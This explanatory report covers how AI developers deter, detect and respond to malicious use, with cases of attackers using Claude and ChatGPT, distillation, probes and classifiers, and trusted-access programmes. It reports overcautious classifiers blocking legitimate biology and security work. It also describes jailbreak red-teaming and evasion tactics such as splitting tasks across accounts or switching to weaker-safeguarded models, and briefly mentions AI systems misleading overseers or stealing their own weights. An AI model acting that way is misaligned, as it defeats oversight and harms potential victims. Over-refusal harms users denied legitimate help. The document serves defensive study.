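# Deterring, detecting and responding to the malicious development and use of AI

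## What is malicious development and use of AI, and what does it mean to deter it?

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system to cause or prepare to cause deliberate harm, such as by breaking into a computer network, committing fraud or building a weapon. Malicious development means building, stealing, copying or altering an AI model for harmful ends or to remove its safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to keep a model from helping with harm, such as training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. AI developers, chip and cloud companies, governments and likely victims all try to discourage, detect and respond to malicious use and development.

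*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early statement of the problem. Its 26 authors, from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI among others, looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out. They also expected attacks that no human could manage unaided, and attacks that would be more finely targeted and harder to trace. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that by November 2026 attackers were increasingly moving from simple requests to teams of AI agents that work with little supervision.

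### Deliberate harm, accidents and AI systems acting on their own

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that calling an outcome "harmful" is a political judgement. A government that buys surveillance software, for instance, will usually describe its use as law enforcement. They keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

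In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause) used Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, against European political parties, media and think tanks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the attacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The attacker then published a dark web service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. The campaign ran for a month, using access keys stolen from paying customers.

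The clearest recent example of malicious development, though a disputed one, involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that trades abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu set out to copy Claude by illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, collected in bulk against the owner's terms. Anthropic counted 273 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day campaign, and 770,609 exchanges in ten days of June 2026 that were used to clean up Claude's recorded reasoning for training. Zhipu later tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models in particular.

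Distillation is an ordinary technique, and a company that uses it to copy a rival's model and save money may harm only that rival. Here the rival is Anthropic, which is also the source of the account. Anthropic argues that the practice is dangerous because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. That is a reason for concern whatever Zhipu intended, but it does not establish that Zhipu wanted the hacking abilities for attacks.

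AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want, for example by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The fourth category, structural risks, covers harm that arises from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

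The categories can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself. But the distinction matters for deterrence, because a threat works only on someone who can weigh it. The prospect of prison won't stop an AI system running a power grid from making mistakes, though testing and careful engineering can reduce them. Shah and colleagues define misuse as conduct against the developer's wishes, which excludes cases where the developer is the offender. Malicious development covers those cases.

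### Who the offenders are

The offenders in Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 range from individuals to states. The company chose its most notable cases, so they show the variety of offenders but give little indication of how common each type is.

Malicious users of AI include organised criminals and commercial surveillance firms as well as the lone hacktivist. Anthropic describes several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and from there took data belonging to roughly 200 of its client organisations. Commercial surveillance firms sell what they build to others. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic links the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean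 intelligence vendor. The work was at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no sign that the later stages had reached real targets.

States run their own operations. One actor, whose conduct Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Contractors, who fall between states and private offenders, are also active. A French advertising agency, for example, ran about 70 fabricated news sites whose politics changed depending on who was paying.

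Investigators used to infer much about an attacker from the quality of the attack. Anthropic believes that inference has weakened because individuals with AI now run campaigns that once took a skilled team. This makes attribution harder, that is, establishing who is behind an operation and with what confidence. It also makes deterrence harder, because a thief who wants money and an intelligence officer protected by a government fear different things.

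### Where someone can intervene

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an offender first needs capabilities, the misuse then causes harm, and other people respond afterwards. Most opportunities to intervene come before the harm occurs.

Large AI models need specialised chips, so a government can restrict who buys those chips, as the United States did in October 2022 with export controls on AI chips going to China. Many developers rent computing power instead, and a cloud company can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before providing the service. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run and alter the model, so a developer may limit how many employees can access them. Most users instead send requests to the developer's own service, where the developer can refuse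 a request, watch for patterns of abuse, close an account or reserve some abilities for vetted users. Potential victims can also protect their own systems by fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them, teaching staff to recognise fraudulent emails and limiting how many employees can open sensitive files.

Some harms also require resources unrelated to AI. A toxin design is of little use without the ingredients, which export controls on chemicals already restrict.

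Early intervention can stop many harms at once, but it also affects more innocent people, because measures nearer the start of the chain from development to harm tend to be less targeted. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that such measures also become less effective as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more; two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Rules that bind a handful of developers become unworkable when there are hundreds, so Bernardi and colleagues want more effort at the end of the chain closest to the victim.

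An intervention at one point can leave the others open. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which cut off further design work but did not affect the platform itself, because it runs on locally installed AI models. Open-weight models pose the same problem on a larger scale, since anyone may download the weights and the developer cannot recall them after release.

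### Denial and punishment

Deterring people means getting them to decide against an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, or difficult or expensive to attempt. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues take this distinction from military strategy, where states use both kinds against one another, and apply it to people who might misuse AI. A company uses denial when it hides its staff's contact details from fraudsters. A court that jails a fraudster is responding to harm already done, but the sentence also deters other people from committing fraud if they believe they would be punished too.

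A filter that blocks a harmful request withholds help once, but this is deterrence by denial only if the user stops trying because they expect further refusals.

How well denial works on its own is disputed. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* challenges the view that denial is the best approach in cyberspace, and argues that holding offenders to account would strengthen deterrence. A good reason to combine denial with punishment is that an attacker who is only blocked loses nothing by trying another target. But punishment requires identifying and reaching the attacker, and many attackers live in countries that will not hand them over.

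### When an offender holds back

A simple condition ties these ideas together. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty. An offender who weighs these things holds back when

*p* × *G* < *C* + *q* × *F*

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) describes the calculation at the core of deterrence, in which attackers proceed only if the chance of success times the value at stake exceeds the cost of the attack. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) adds the chance of capture and the penalty to a model in which attackers and defenders adapt to one another. In that model, even a small chance of enforcement markedly reduces attacks, but evidence about real offenders is needed to tell whether real penalties have this effect.

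In this example with invented numbers, a criminal considers using an AI model to help steal a company's customer records. The chance of success is 30%, the records would sell for $100,000, and the attempt costs $10,000. The chance of being caught is 5%, and the criminal considers the penalty equal to losing $200,000. The expected gain of $30,000 exceeds the $20,000 in cost and expected penalty, so the criminal goes ahead. Each later row of the table changes only one term.

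| Change | Measure that could cause it | *p* × *G* | *C* + *q* × *F* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $30,000 | $20,000 | Goes ahead |
| Chance of success falls to 15% | Repaired software at the company; a model that refuses to help | $15,000 | $20,000 | Holds back |
| Gain falls to $60,000 | The company keeps fewer records worth stealing | $18,000 | $20,000 | Holds back |
| Cost rises to $25,000 | Identity checks and bans that make AI access expensive to obtain | $30,000 | $35,000 | Holds back |
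| Chance of being caught rises to 12% | Monitoring, and shared information that helps police identify the thief | $30,000 | $34,000 | Holds back |
| Penalty rises to $450,000 | Longer sentences, larger fines | $30,000 | $32,500 | Holds back |

Denial works on the chance of success, the gain and the cost. Punishment works on the chance of being caught and the penalty, which are multiplied together, so even a severe penalty has no effect if the chance of being caught is zero. If the same criminal lives where no police force will act, the condition reduces to *p* × *G* < *C*. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) turns this into a threshold for the defender: attacks stop paying once the chance of detecting and blocking them exceeds 1 − *C*/*G*. With the invented numbers, that threshold is 90%, and it rises to 98% if AI cuts the cost of the attempt from $10,000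 to $2,000.

That last change is the most worrying. Anthropic finds that autonomous AI reduces the skill and labour a campaign needs but leaves the possible payoff much the same, so targets that were once hardly worth attacking become worthwhile. AI may also raise the chance of success. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, that chance depends on how much the attacker spends, and AI can make the same spending more likely to succeed.

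The calculation assumes that offenders know the real odds, but they act on what they believe the odds to be. The gain can also be hard to quantify. The hacktivist who exposed political opponents was not after money, so any figure would be a guess. The condition also compares an attempt with doing nothing, when most offenders have other options. In one case, denial protected one model but moved the problem to others. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking abilities from Fable, a Claude model with stronger safeguards in that area. By Anthropic's account, it gave up, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

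### How detection and response feed back into deterrence

Detection and response come after an offence has begun, but they can make later offences less likely to succeed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They then ban the accounts and use the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking. It used an analysis of them to update its classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check whether a request or an answer is of a forbidden kind.

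A ban makes it harder to try again, and a better classifier lowers the chance of success. Attribution makes a penalty possible. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could let police with a warrant trace text to the user who generated it. They expect this to discourage further attempts, but it could do so only if would-be offenders knew about it.

Deterrence also depends on how quickly defenders find and repair software flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this as a game in which the defender commits to a level of effort and the attacker then chooses the best response. The defender discovers flaws at a rate *m* and repairs them at a rate *μ*. The attacker searches with productivity *r*, values getting in at *v* and pays *c* for each unit of search. The first unit of search is worth *vr*/(*mμ*) to the attacker, so the attacker does best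 not to search at all once *mμ* reaches *vr*/*c*. A defender who repairs flaws twice as fast can reach this threshold with half the rate of discovery. Below the threshold, defense still lowers the attacker's chance of getting in, which is one half when *mμ* is a quarter of *vr*/*c*.

Attackers also adapt when they are caught, and AI has made adapting easier. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuild it until they didn't. Such a group used to need weeks of skilled work to recover from detection. If replacing what was detected takes almost no effort, detection adds little to the effort an attack requires, and the defender has to rely on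 other factors to deter it.

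## How do AI developers detect malicious use of their models?

AI developers look for malicious use in the traffic on their own services. Automated systems check each request and answer, other systems search an account's history for patterns, and human investigators study the cases that look serious. Outsiders also supply leads. None of this works on a model that an offender has downloaded, because the developer receives no traffic from it.

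### Classifiers on requests and answers

Developers train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden conversations. The classifier scores new text by how likely it is to be harmful, and developers choose the score at which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent users.

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

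The Anthropic researchers had people attack both versions with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attackers sought detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. Two successes are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The new classifier also cost 50% more to run.

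### Probes on a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, known as activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a warning. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes

*P*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Developers find *w* and *b* by training on labelled conversations.

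Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already produced. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

One odd word can make the probe's score jump, so the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training. Harmful conversations can also begin innocently, and if training treated every word of them as harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

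The resulting probe stopped nearly as many recorded jailbreaks as a small classifier, but it flagged harmless science questions more often, so it is better suited to a first check than to a final decision. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores with roughly equal weight. The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation.

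In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in this system, and no attack worked on all eight questions. An earlier two-stage version also withstood the main test, but expert attackers working outside that test bypassed that version using automated tools and considerable effort. The refusal rate does not measure how many of the refused requests were dangerous.

OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model should check. Sometimes the slower check runs in parallel so that users do not have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds a problem.

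Probes and classifiers can't reliably detect what a user intends to do with an answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, changing code or building a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that one group of scammers, probably in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. The group used ChatGPT mostly to translate its messages to and from victims.

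### An account's behaviour over time

Developers can detect some misuse only by comparing several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

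Developers can also look for repeated attempts to get past a refusal, accounts that act together, and sudden changes in how a customer uses the service. Warning signs can then affect how the model responds to later requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model refuses a wider range of requests that could serve either good or bad ends when they come from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

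Offenders can evade checks on single requests by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces, but the pieces may still form a pattern in the account's history. If they spread the pieces over several accounts, each account contains less evidence, and the developer must work out that the accounts are connected. This is possible even on a large scale. Anthropic, for example, linked nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba.

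Malicious use is harder to detect when it is spread across several companies' models, because each developer has records only of how its own models were used. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. OpenAI found signs that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The reports also described the use of locally installed AI models, especially Chinese ones.

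Stolen access keys let attackers send requests under an honest customer's name. A key is the code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the AI service. The best clue to a theft is a change in the customer's usual behaviour, which a developer can notice only if it has a record of that behaviour. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

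### Tips and human investigation

Anthropic also gets leads from intelligence partners and public sources. These can reveal misuse that looked harmless from inside the service, for example when a victim finds an attacker's tools or a researcher traces a network of fake accounts. But outsiders are more likely to notice operations that have already reached a target, so their tips often come late.

Language and working hours can help investigators identify a user. In one OpenAI case, a small group of accounts drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland, rather than the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong, and they were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably originated in China. Some users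 disclose their own involvement, as when a few workers in Cambodian scam operations gave their occupation as "scammer" while asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

Investigators can also check what they find in an account against outside information. OpenAI's investigators looked into the supposed law firms in the recovery scam and found no evidence of state bar licences. The firms' street addresses did not appear to exist.

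Developers find it harder to establish how much damage an operation did. One romance scam appeared to target hundreds of people at a time and bring in thousands of dollars a day, but those figures came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. A developer can see scammers preparing but cannot see the payments, which happen on a messaging app or at a bank.

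### Why most first alarms are false

Human investigation is slow, so automated systems first have to narrow down which users to investigate. Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious (all figures in this example are invented). A detector that catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 950 malicious accounts and 99,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

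More generally, if *r* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless accounts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When *r* is tiny, the result depends heavily on *f*. Catching every malicious account would barely improve it, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%.

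Developers can also add a second stage that examines only the flagged accounts. The table shows the results if that stage also catches 95% of the malicious accounts it receives, under two assumptions about its false alarms.

| System | Malicious accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two independent stages, each with 1% false alarms | about 903 | about 1,000 | 47% |
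| Two stages, where the second wrongly flags 20% of the harmless accounts it receives | about 903 | about 20,000 | 4.3% |

An investigator who could review 20 accounts a day would need more than 5,000 working days to check the accounts flagged by one stage, and only about 95 with two independent stages. However, the second stage misses about 48 malicious accounts that the first caught, and it never receives the 50 that the first missed.

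The 47% figure is correct only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. The harmless accounts that reach the second stage are those that the first stage wrongly flagged. Many might belong to security professionals who test their own companies' defences and ask much the same questions as attackers. A second classifier trained on similar examples would probably flag many of these accounts too. The last row of the table therefore uses a much higher false-alarm rate.

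Stages are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information. Using recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a classifier agreed less closely than scores from two classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. They compared the methods on attempted jailbreaks, so their results provide little evidence about whether the probe and the classifier wrongly flag the same innocent users. A human investigator can use information that differs more, such as whether a law firm exists.

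Most first alarms are likely to be false, so it makes sense for developers to respond to them mildly, such as with a second check or an answer from a weaker model, and to ban users only on stronger evidence.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, examines the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which the company banned for using Claude for hacking. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. They are a subset of the accounts banned for hacking during the year studied, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about what their users did.

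The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the methods it described to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups specific techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under broader tactics, such as gaining access to a system. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

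Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 users (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, which makes the whole score zero if any factor is zero. The researchers added them so that someone who had built working malicious software would still score highly even if no victim was known. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

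The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Some changes in behaviour are consistent with this rise. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, or sending deceptive messages to gain access, fell by 8.6%. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the higher scores. The scores also draw on Anthropic's own classifiers, so changes to those classifiers could have altered the scores even if users' behaviour had stayed the same.

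Counting techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue can also underestimate the risk a user poses. A state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic stopped in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human help, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

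The study cannot show how common misuse is or how much of it Anthropic misses. The 832 accounts could be 80% of 1,040 offenders or 1% of 83,200. The mix of offences may also be misleading. Malicious software may be easier to recognise than commands that resemble a network administrator's ordinary work, in which case the 67.3% partly reflects what Anthropic is good at detecting.

A developer could learn more by having testers imitate attackers and counting how many of them it catches, though this covers only the kinds of attack the testers think of. It could also investigate a random sample of accounts. If 1 in 10,000 users were malicious, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain one malicious user on average, and investigators would have to examine the conversations of thousands of innocent people to find them.

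### Practice at Google and Microsoft

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google counters misuse of its main AI model, Gemini, by using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling malicious accounts. Google also has information that a company selling only AI would lack, because its incident response business, Mandiant, helps organisations that attackers have broken into. Google Threat Intelligence Group combines what it learns from Gemini with Mandiant's work, so Google can come across an attacker either as a Gemini user or as an intruder in a client's network.

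Microsoft also studies attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team published a report on attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Anthropic had found the suspected Russian espionage group using. Microsoft hosts other companies' models as well. Customers can use Claude through its Foundry platform, where Anthropic's data retention rules still apply. A customer whose Microsoft subscription stores no data must normally create a separate subscription to use Anthropic's strongest models.

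### The dispute over privacy

To look for patterns over time, developers need a record of what users wrote, which may include a company's secrets or a patient's medical details. When business customers connect their software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of these logs.

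In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for requests and answers on every platform. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out.

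Many business customers accepted the security argument but could not easily comply. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of their reasons. Law firms, banks and drug companies handle material that only certain people may see, and a company that gives its data to another supplier may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Each false alarm that reaches a human reviewer may also expose an innocent customer's work.

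Anthropic replied that some attacks show up only across many requests, so it cannot delete each request as soon as it has checked it. According to Anthropic, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and only a small group of approved reviewers can do so, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, and says that it does not train its models on the data without permission. Axios reported that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

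OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, which keeps a customer's content on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Customers can investigate the problem themselves and decide whether to share more.

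Anthropic then announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers can store the data themselves and receive the warnings directly. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a change of course, but the 30-day rule was still the default in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can use some of the strongest models without data retention until the new arrangement is ready.

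Both systems protect confidential material better than storage that the developer can read, but they make investigation harder. A customer whose access key has been stolen has good reason to investigate a warning and is well placed to recognise work that is not its own, but a customer that is itself the offender has no reason to investigate honestly. The developer can still act on an automated warning, but it may have to decide without reading the conversations, even though most early warnings are likely to be false.

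These options are for businesses. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover ChatGPT's free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, and Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations before it introduced the 30-day rule.

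## How do developers decide who may use the most dangerous capabilities?

Developers can withhold a capability from the public but give it to people they have vetted, an arrangement known as trusted access. It is most developed in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders make much the same requests. A request to find a flaw in a program looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, so a filter with no information about the user can't block attackers without also blocking defenders.

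Trusted access is a form of deterrence by denial. The public version of the model gives attackers less help, and to get the fuller version they have to pass vetting or take over a vetted user's account. Defenders also gain time to fix flaws before attackers get a model of similar ability.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave the model to a group of organisations including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to use it to look for vulnerabilities in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

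An attacker needs to find a vulnerability and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence, including about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, but that the practical gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear.

Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in more than 15 countries, and explained its choice in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It looked for organisations with code so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

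By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A subset of the organisations later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). These counts come from the partners, and attackers can still exploit a discovered vulnerability until someone repairs it. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the programme had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

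The head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5.

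In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system tells the user about the switch. This limits an attacker to what the older model would have provided, while still giving a competent answer to a student whose harmless question about viruses is flagged.

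Anthropic reported that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate could be much higher for a few professions. For example, if 4% of sessions involved security or biology, the classifiers could redirect all of them and the overall share could still be below 5%.

Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours. Specialist testing organisations also found none that worked for long tasks the model carries out as an agent, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak but left out the institute's progress.

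Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that casual attackers would fail, but weaker evidence that a patient, well-funded group would. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

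Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended both models until the end of the month because of US export controls. Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier.

### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block even requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, so they stopped some harmless ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added in June flagged still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

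Security professionals had complained about such filters before Fable 5. Red teams attack an organisation's systems, with permission, to expose weaknesses. In April a red team member described being blocked by Anthropic's new safeguards in the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Losing access to AI agents handicaps red teams because the agents greatly speed up their research and the writing of test attacks. Criminals who use stolen accounts or open-weight models may not face the same filters. When Fable 5 came out, researchers also objected to the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and security, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported.

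Anthropic answered that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have kept the model from users for weeks or months. It also argued that dangerous and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A skilled offender can therefore present weapons work as ordinary research.

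Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, then narrowed the classifier in August. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

This change most helped doctors, nurses and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The researchers with the strongest complaint therefore still needed another way to get access.

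In cybersecurity, Anthropic changed which uses it permits. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version, released in September, is allowed to search for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. This is close to the distinction Epoch AI had drawn. Penetration testing (simulating an attack) remained off limits, as did searching for flaws in a finished program without its source code. That last restriction may exist because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while outsiders often don't.

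Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from allowing more requests, so it does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. Fewer interventions also do not show how many dangerous requests the classifiers now miss. Anthropic checked that the revised biology classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it could still miss a lot of it.

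### Anthropic's verification programmes

Vetted users can have many of these restrictions lifted. Until October, Anthropic ran Glasswing alongside its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the two would merge into one programme with three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Each tier includes a Mythos model, but the safeguards differ by tier.

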